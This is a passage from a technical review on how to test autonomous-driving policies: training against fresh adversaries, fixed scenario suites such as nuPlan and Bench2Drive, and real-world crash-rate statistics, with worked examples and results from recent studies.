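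Driving is more like these games than like Go, so developers need to set limits on the training adversary, just as testers need to define which attackers are permitted.

### Why several adversaries help and where the gain stops

Vinitsky and colleagues start each episode by drawing one adversary at random from a group that trains alongside the robot. If the robot leans north to resist one adversary, another can exploit this by pushing from the other side. The method doesn't reward the adversaries for being different. Instead, the researchers rely on different random starting weights and the randomness of learning to keep them from becoming alike.

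The researchers offer two explanations for the benefit of training against a group. The group may stand in for a mixed strategy, which a single adversary cannot represent, or a larger group may simply be more likely to contain one strong adversary. They suggest giving a single adversary an extra random input so that it could vary its strategy. If it worked as well as a group, that would support the first explanation. One could also train a new policy against only the strongest member of a group. If that policy were as robust as one trained against the whole group, the group's variety would matter less than the strength of its best member.

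To see why the gain slows down, suppose each adversary has a 20 per cent chance of learning to cut in from the right, and the developers have 2,500 training episodes to divide among the adversaries.

| Adversaries | Chance that at least one learns the attack | Episodes per adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2,500 |
| 3 | 49% | 833 |
| 10 | 89% | 250 |
| 25 | 99.6% | 100 |

Going from 10 to 25 adversaries adds about 11 points of coverage but leaves each with less than half as much training. In practice, the 20 per cent would fall as training got shorter, so coverage could decline. If the adversaries' controls or training method prevent all of them from learning the attack, a larger group doesn't help.

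The experiments are consistent with this. With the total amount of training fixed, the hopper's results improved up to three adversaries, then roughly declined up to eleven, the most tested. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect the decline came from training each adversary too little, but they did not confirm this. ARC, also with a fixed total, did best with 25 adversaries and worse with 50, the next setting tested. Czempin and Gleave found that robustness rose with population size, but their total training rose too. The best number therefore depends on the total amount of training, and neither 3 nor 25 is a sensible default for another driving policy.

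Another drawback of drawing adversaries evenly is that the policy learns to do well on average, whereas residual exploitability depends on the worst case. If one adversary out of 25 causes a crash in half of its episodes and the others cause none, the average crash rate is only 2 per cent. Developers could draw the most harmful adversaries more often, and Vinitsky and colleagues mention training on a subset of the strongest as a possible extension.

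More elaborate populations have not solved the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze policies trained to play the fighting game Street Fighter and trained a fresh PPO opponent against each until the opponent stopped improving. Two population methods produced policies that were harder to exploit: League, which includes opponents trained specifically to find weaknesses, and PSRO, which repeatedly adds a policy trained against a mixture of earlier ones. But the fresh opponents eventually won more than half of their games against policies from every method. Humans could also beat the policies fairly consistently with a defensive posture and well-timed low kicks.

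### Telling the causes apart

Testers can narrow down the cause of an overfitting gap if they saved the policy before co-training and saved both the policy and the adversary at several points during it.

| Likely cause | Typical results | Run that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised habit | The training adversary does little harm, but similar adversaries from other runs do a lot | Change the timing, speed or side of the training adversary's own attack |
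| Untried type of attack | Several fresh adversaries of the same kind do little harm, but one of a different kind does a lot | Run the new attack against the policy from before co-training |
| Forgetting | The final policy fails against an old adversary or in ordinary traffic that an earlier version handled | Run every saved adversary against every saved policy |
| Weak training adversary | The training adversary does little harm even to policies that never met it | Continue its training against the frozen policy |

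Suppose a training adversary causes crashes in 3 per cent of episodes and a fresh one of the same kind causes them in 30 per cent. The policy may have memorised the training adversary's habits, or the training adversary may have been weak. To find out which, the testers first run the training adversary against the policy as it was before co-training. If it causes crashes in 40 per cent of episodes, it was strong and the policy learned to resist it. If it causes them in 4 per cent, it was probably too weak. The testers should repeat this with earlier saved versions of the adversary, because it may have lost attacks that once worked as it adapted to each new version of the policy.

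If the adversary was strong, the testers next delay its braking by half a second. A rise in the crash rate from 3 to 25 per cent suggests that the co-trained policy had learned the timing. The delay might also make the attack harder for any driver to avoid, so the testers need to try it on the earlier policy too. If that policy's crash rate stays at about 40 per cent, the rise is specific to the co-trained policy. If the delay makes no difference to either policy, they should look at how the fresh adversary causes its crashes, since it may use a different manoeuvre.

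When a different kind of attack succeeds, developers can try it on the earlier policy to see whether co-training created the weakness. If a cut-in defeats both policies equally often, the weakness probably predates co-training, and developers should let the training adversary cut in. If it defeats only the co-trained policy, co-training introduced the weakness, perhaps by teaching the car to drive close to one side of its lane.

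Testers should change the adversaries' training and their number separately. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that teams in the strategy game StarCraft II, which had retrained to resist hostile units, collapsed when the attackers were retrained and the number of attackers changed. Either change could have caused the collapse. Testing the teams against retrained attackers in the original number would separate the two effects. A driving test that replaces one hostile car with two newly trained ones has the same problem.

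Identifying forgetting requires comparing crash rates from different points in training. Suppose the policy crashes in 28 per cent of episodes against the second adversary at the end of training. If the rate was 5 per cent after round 3, the policy lost a skill, but if it was about 28 per cent throughout, the policy never had that skill. Comparing ordinary driving before and after co-training shows in the same way whether everyday skill has declined.

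A policy can have several of these problems at once. The retrained runner had forgotten how to handle a normal opponent and could still be tripped. More games against the normal opponent would address the first problem, but the runner could learn to deal with tripping only by playing an adversary that tripped it.

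## Comparison with fixed scenario suites and crash rates

Developers can also judge a driving policy without training an adversary. They can score it on a fixed scenario suite, which is a set of test situations chosen in advance and kept the same for every policy, or count its crashes over a long distance in ordinary traffic. For some decisions, these methods are better than testing against fresh adversaries.

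### What each method estimates

All three methods average harm over many episodes. They differ in who decides how the other vehicles behave.

| Method | Who decides how other vehicles behave | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh adversaries | A program that has practised against this frozen policy | Harm from the worst attacker found, a lower bound on W(π) |
| Fixed scenario suite | The people who built the suite, without reference to this policy | Average performance in the chosen situations |
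| Crash rate | Whoever happens to be on the road, or a model of them | Average harm per mile in that traffic |

If the suite's traffic stays within the permitted attacker set, and both tests use the same starting scenes and harm measure, the average harm in the suite can't exceed W(π). The same is true of ordinary traffic. The suite result is therefore a lower bound on worst-case harm, but a good result doesn't rule out severe worst-case harm, as policy A showed in the three-policy example. Testers can also use the suite to check their attack, because an adversary that causes less average harm than the suite must be too weak.

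### The case for a fixed suite

A fixed scenario suite puts every policy through the same situations, needs little computing and reveals failures that people can watch and explain. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two policies by self-play, with copies of the policy driving the other moving vehicles in simulated traffic. They tested both on three standard sets of routes in the CARLA simulator. The policies scored between 17 and 30 out of 100, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system.

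The researchers explained much of the gap by watching the failures. The training simulator penalised a car for touching a red stop line, but the line crossed only the car's own lane. In about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected, the car had swerved into the oncoming lane to avoid the line. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines running a red light differently from the training simulator. An adversary rewarded for crashes might never have exposed the swerving, because running a red light on an empty road doesn't cause a crash.

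The better policy's car was in 15 collisions with other vehicles, but in three of them another vehicle hit it from behind, in one an oncoming vehicle strayed into its path, and in one it was already touching another car when the route began. There were few enough collisions for the researchers to review each one, which is impractical for the thousands of crashes an attack can produce.

### Current scores on nuPlan

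nuPlan is a benchmark built from recordings of real driving. Its tests are closed-loop, meaning that the simulator carries out the policy's actions and the policy has to deal with the consequences. Researchers commonly report results on three sets of 15-second scenes: Val14 (1,118 scenes), Test14-hard (272) and Test14-random (261). In non-reactive mode, the other road users follow their recorded paths. In reactive mode, the intelligent driver model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's speed from its distance to the car ahead and their relative speed, controls many of the vehicles. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, safety, rule-following and comfort.

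The newest results come from *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report by Xiaomi's electric-car division. *DriveZero* trains a policy called DriveRL with reinforcement learning. In the version shown here, DriveRL also simulates up to 64 actions a few steps ahead before choosing one.

| Driver | Val14, non-reactive | Val14, reactive | Test14-hard, non-reactive | Test14-hard, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
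| Recorded human drive, replayed | 93.53 | 80.32 | 85.96 | 68.80 |
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 92.84 | 92.12 | 65.08 | 75.19 |
| Plan-R1, a learned planner | 88.98 | 87.69 | 77.45 | 77.20 |
| DriveRL with search | 95.54 | 94.53 | 91.13 | 89.15 |

DriveRL with search averages 93.57 over all three sets and both modes. It has the highest score in every column of the report's comparison except one, where DriveRL without search scores 0.03 points higher.

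The human drive is a recording and can't respond when the IDM cars leave their original paths, so DriveRL's 20-point lead over it in the last column doesn't mean that DriveRL drives better than a person. In the two middle rows, PDM-Closed beats Plan-R1 on Val14 but loses to it on Test14-hard, by 12 points in non-reactive mode. Whoever picks the scenes can therefore influence which planner wins, even without meaning to. For example, a suite made up of scenes where one planner had failed would put that planner at a disadvantage.

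### Training for the test

DriveRL trained on an equal mix of scenes with replayed traffic and scenes with IDM traffic, the two kinds that nuPlan uses for testing. This breaks no rule, but the test did not expose the policy to any new kind of traffic.

The developers also trained a version with self-play, in which the policy controlled some of the surrounding cars. They expected it to learn more natural interaction, but its nuPlan scores improved little. *DriveZero* attributes this to the benchmark, whose IDM traffic does not reward better interaction. The developers use self-play for the policy they deploy on real roads, but the headline nuPlan scores come from the version without it.

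Newer suites improve the images more than the behavior of other vehicles. *Lao Siji* (2026) tests camera-based driving on AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey, which reconstruct real scenes and render them from the policy's current position. In the AlpaSim track it uses, the other vehicles still replay their recorded movements.

Fresh adversaries are harder to train for than a fixed scenario suite, because they do not exist until the policy is frozen. Developers can still prepare for the type of attack they expect. For example, if they know the test will use only lead cars that brake, they can co-train the policy against only those.

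### When the test software does the driving

Faults in a suite's software can also make its results misleading. Bench2Drive, a suite for policies that drive from camera images, has 220 CARLA routes, each built around one difficult situation. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a driving score of 77.90 and a success rate of 55 per cent, the best in its own comparison.

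Most of the tested policies output a planned path, which Bench2Drive's controller turns into steering. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that the controller often ignored the policy's path and steered towards a point on the route instead, in some situations for more than half of the frames. They switched this off and retested UniAD and VAD, two widely cited driving networks, on a ten-route subset. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. A program that ignored the cameras, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the route point scored 48.57.

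On the default test, the two networks had looked equal, and barely better than a program with no visual input. After the researchers also corrected the placement of the route points, VAD scored 59.32 and UniAD 26.06. Ten routes are too few for precise scores, but a fall of 34 points is hard to explain by chance.

The suite's comfort score had a different fault. It counted comfortable seconds, so a stationary car's score kept rising. Across eight models, the score's correlation with time spent standing still was 0.97.

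Testing with fresh adversaries does not fix the steering fault. If testers attack a policy through a controller that corrects its steering, they measure the exploitability of the policy and controller together. They should also attack a blind baseline, such as the constant-speed program, and use the controller that the real vehicle will have.

### Planners in normal and adversarial traffic

Two studies scored planners in both normal and adversarial traffic, which helps show whether an ordinary suite already puts them in the right order.

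*Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du et al., 2025) tested UniAD and VAD on about 500 segments of real traffic recordings, running each segment twice. In the first run, the surrounding vehicles replayed the recording while the planner drove. In the second, one vehicle followed a path chosen to hit the car on its recorded trajectory. The method selected this path from 32 candidates much as CAT does, with an added preference for smooth motion, and did not train an attacker.

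| Result | UniAD, normal | VAD, normal | UniAD, attacked | VAD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments completed | 86.7% | 80.6% | 39.8% | 40.8% |
| No-collision score | 0.892 | 0.854 | 0.550 | 0.574 |
| Driving quality (PDMS) | 0.721 | 0.674 | 0.430 | 0.446 |
| Overall driving score | 0.683 | 0.615 | 0.356 | 0.340 |

UniAD leads on all four measures in normal traffic. Under attack, VAD leads on the first three, but UniAD still has the higher overall score, which also accounts for how much of the route each planner covered. VAD's lead in completed segments is one percentage point, or five segments out of 500, and could easily be due to chance. UniAD's lead in normal traffic was about 30 segments, so the attack eliminated a real lead but did not clearly put VAD ahead.

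The planners also worked from computer-generated images, in which UniAD detected objects much less accurately than in real photographs (precision of 18.5 versus 37.9). The same image generator produced both kinds of traffic, so poor images alone can't explain the drop. But they may have made an unexpected vehicle harder to detect, and if so, the attack would do less harm to a car with real cameras.

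In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) took a network that predicts how traffic will move and trained it to make selected vehicles hinder Plan-R1, whose parameters they kept frozen. At most two vehicles could attack in any scene.

Training a pair of attackers required measuring how much each vehicle contributed. In an invented example, the planner earns 10 points when nobody attacks, 8 when only the first vehicle does, 9 when only the second does, and 4 when both do. Removing the first vehicle from the pair raises the planner's result from 4 to 9, so that vehicle contributes 5 points. By the same reasoning, the second contributes 4 and the pair contributes 6. Each attacker's reward combined its own contribution with the pair's, so a vehicle could earn credit for blocking an escape route even if it did little harm alone.

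Nie and colleagues then froze the attacker and trained Plan-R1 further against it to produce AWM-Planner. Finally, they ran seven planners on Test14-hard, both in ordinary simulated traffic and in traffic that included the attacker. The last two columns give the changes in progress score and collision score, where a fall means worse performance.

| Planner | Normal score | Score under attack | Change | Progress | Collisions |
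|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM-Planner | 77.67 | 74.53 | −3.14 | −4.53 | −1.84 |
| PLUTO | 76.63 | 73.60 | −3.03 | −6.36 | −0.40 |
| Plan-R1 | 75.86 | 71.71 | −4.15 | −5.10 | −0.91 |
| Diffusion Planner | 70.81 | 68.10 | −2.71 | −3.81 | −1.07 |
| PlanTF | 69.62 | 66.89 | −2.73 | −4.32 | +0.74 |
| PDM-Closed | 65.45 | 64.20 | −1.25 | −3.60 | +1.29 |
| IDM with lane changes | 55.64 | 53.21 | −2.43 | −4.59 | −0.36 |

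The seven planners rank in the same order in both kinds of traffic. The attack mostly slowed the cars down. Collision scores moved by less than two points, and two planners scored slightly better under attack, so a test that counted only crashes would barely have detected the attack.

The unchanged order is also weak evidence of the order that fresh adversaries would produce. The attacker did the most damage to Plan-R1, the planner it had trained against, which lost 4.15 points. The five planners not used in its training lost 2.43 on average. Testing with an attacker that isn't retrained for each planner understates exploitability by different amounts for different planners. AWM-Planner had apparently trained against this same attacker, yet it lost more than any of those five. It is based on Plan-R1 and may have kept some of its weaknesses.

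A better test would train a new attacker against each of the seven frozen planners, with the same budget and the same limit of two attacking vehicles. It would still not show what three cooperating vehicles could do.

### The case for crash rates

A crash rate from real roads measures the harm that people care about. Nobody has to imagine the dangerous situations in advance, so the rate includes crashes caused by a dirty sensor or a road layout missing from every scenario suite. The rate also reflects how often each danger occurs, which neither a suite nor an attack can show.

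The drawback is the distance needed. Suppose human drivers are involved in r deaths per mile, and a driverless fleet has driven n miles without one. If the fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of such a clean record would be

e^(−rn)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the fleet is no worse, this chance has to fall to 5 per cent, so

n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3.0 / r

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

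One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. A fleet whose true death rate was 20 per cent below the human rate would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing, at the same confidence level, that its rate is lower.

Less serious crashes are more common, so comparing their rates takes fewer miles. Suppose that human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles and the fleet has one. Under the same standard, about 2.7 million miles would be enough to show that the fleet's rate is lower. But a fleet that avoids many minor crashes may not avoid the same share of fatal ones. The human and fleet figures also have to cover similar roads, times of day and weather, and use the same definition of a crash. People leave many minor collisions unreported, while an automated car can record every contact, so raw counts can make the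 fleet look worse than it is.

After a software update, miles driven with the old version are evidence about the new one only if the two behave alike. A developer that retrains its policy every few months may never collect 275 million miles with any single version.

Crash rates are least informative about rare failures. Suppose a dangerous manoeuvre happens once in every 5 million miles, and the policy crashes 40 per cent of the time when it does. A fleet that drives 10 million miles will meet the manoeuvre twice on average, and has a 45 per cent chance of recording no crash of this kind. A fresh adversary allowed to make the manoeuvre can repeat it thousands of times a day.

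Simulation makes it easy to accumulate mileage, but the resulting crash rate depends on the simulated drivers. *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020) points out that a simulator based on recorded traffic leaves out any dangerous pattern missing from the recordings. Gigaflow shows how much the rate can depend on the traffic. According to Sisask and colleagues, it drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents (collisions or departures from the road) when its own policy controlled the traffic. That figure measures how well the policy drives among copies of itself. Gigaflow still had both kinds of incident on two of the three sets of CARLA routes, even though those routes are far shorter.

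### Cost, repeatability and fairness

Running all three nuPlan sets in both modes amounts to about 14 hours of simulated driving. Attacks need far more, up to about 1,000 hours per policy in *ARC*, which used five attackers with 2,500 episodes each. This estimate assumes that the attack episodes lasted as long as those in *ARC*'s co-training, up to five minutes each. The 275 million miles correspond to 11 million hours on real roads.

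Anyone can rerun a fixed scenario suite, but a policy may drive differently each time. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports three runs of one Bench2Drive route with each of two expert programs. The rule-based expert repeated its speeds exactly, while the reinforcement-learning expert's speeds varied between runs by an average standard deviation of 3.02 m/s. A published suite score should therefore come from several runs.

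Attack results vary more than scores on a fixed scenario suite, because a new training run can produce a different attacker. Testers can make a particular result repeatable by publishing the trained attackers and the frozen policy. Another laboratory can then check the reported harm without repeating the search, and try to find a more harmful attack. Crash rates can't be repeated in this way, because no one can drive the same real miles again.

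A fixed scenario suite tests every policy on the same scenes. This seems the fairest way to compare policies, but the scenes can suit one policy better than another, as the results for PDM-Closed and Plan-R1 showed. With freshly trained adversaries, policies don't all face the same opponent, which critics of worst-case testing consider a flaw.

### Does each policy need its own attacker?

W(π) is defined by the attacker that does the most harm to a particular policy, so two policies may face different attackers. One objection is that their scores then can't be compared, but using the same attacker for both would measure something else. In the study by Nie and colleagues, AWM-Planner led Plan-R1 by 1.81 points in normal traffic and by 2.82 under attack. Some of the 1.01-point increase may exist only because the attacker had specialised in Plan-R1.

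The rules and the training budget have to be the same for every policy, and some adaptive tests don't meet this standard. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that surrounds the tested car with simulated vehicles or with real ones on a test field. The platform's attack raised the share of hazardous events, defined by a time to collision below 2.5 seconds, from 2.64 to 5.80 per cent. However, the platform makes the surrounding traffic more aggressive when the car is coping well. This helps find a car's limits, but it gives better cars a harder test, so two cars with the same share of hazardous events may differ greatly in safety.

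Luck in training the attackers still affects the results, as the statistics of attack runs showed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of attacks on image classifiers, offers a partial remedy in running many attacks and keeping the most successful one for each image. In driving, suppose two attackers each cause a crash in 30 out of 100 scenes, with 10 scenes in common. Either attacker alone scores 30 per cent, but an attacker that chose the right method for each scene would score 50 per cent. Such an attacker belongs to the permitted set if it can recognise the scene from what it is allowed to observe. As with any attacker chosen for its results, testers then need new episodes to measure the harm.

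### Does hostility matter if it is rare?

Very few drivers try to cause a crash, so a policy's result against a trained attacker predicts road deaths poorly. In the example above, the dangerous manoeuvre adds only 0.08 crashes per million miles, and a developer might reasonably fix a more common problem first.

However, the manoeuvre could become more common if people learned that it reliably made a certain company's cars crash, whereas publicising an ordinary mechanical fault doesn't make it more frequent. If the manoeuvre became a hundred times as common, it would add 8 crashes per million miles. A distracted driver may also perform it by accident, slowing down, speeding up and braking without thinking about the car behind. Guo and colleagues' adjustable attacker can be used to look for such cases, since a policy that fails at the mildest settings may also fail in ordinary traffic.

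The stronger reply is that developers claim co-training protects against hostile traffic, and testing a protection means trying to defeat it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for researchers who defend machine-learning systems, considers an evaluation fundamentally flawed if it doesn't try to defeat the defence. This applies whether the goal is to stop malicious attackers, find the worst case or compare machines with people. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* adds that the attack must come after the defence is complete. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) applies the same reasoning to Google's language model and warns that testing a defence with attacks that don't adapt to it overestimates its security.

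These works deal with digital attackers, who can often try thousands of inputs in private with little risk or expense. A hostile driver gets few attempts and risks injury and arrest, which is one more reason to report attack effort alongside harm. The argument also applies only to claims of robustness. A company that claims only to have fewer crashes than human drivers can support that with a crash rate, without a trained adversary.

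### Choosing a method for a decision

Developers who want to know whether a recent change broke something should run a fixed suite, because it takes only hours and each failure points to a particular scene. They should keep some scenes out of training and include a simple baseline, such as the constant-speed program.

Testing whether co-training worked requires training fresh adversaries against the version of the policy intended for release. A fixed scenario suite can reveal a weakness, but passing it doesn't show that an attacker would fail to find one.

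To know whether a fleet injures fewer people than human drivers would on the same streets, a city or an insurer needs a crash rate with a matched human baseline. Before the fleet has driven enough miles to estimate that rate, scenario suites and adversarial attacks can justify limits on where and how fast it may drive, but they can't supply the rate.

When one policy has the better suite score and another withstands attacks better, a buyer's choice depends on where the vehicles will drive. A shuttle on a closed industrial site, where every other driver works for the same company, will rarely meet a hostile manoeuvre, so the buyer can give more weight to a suite built from that site's traffic. Resistance to attack should count for more for a taxi service in a large city, where anyone may try a trick they have seen online.
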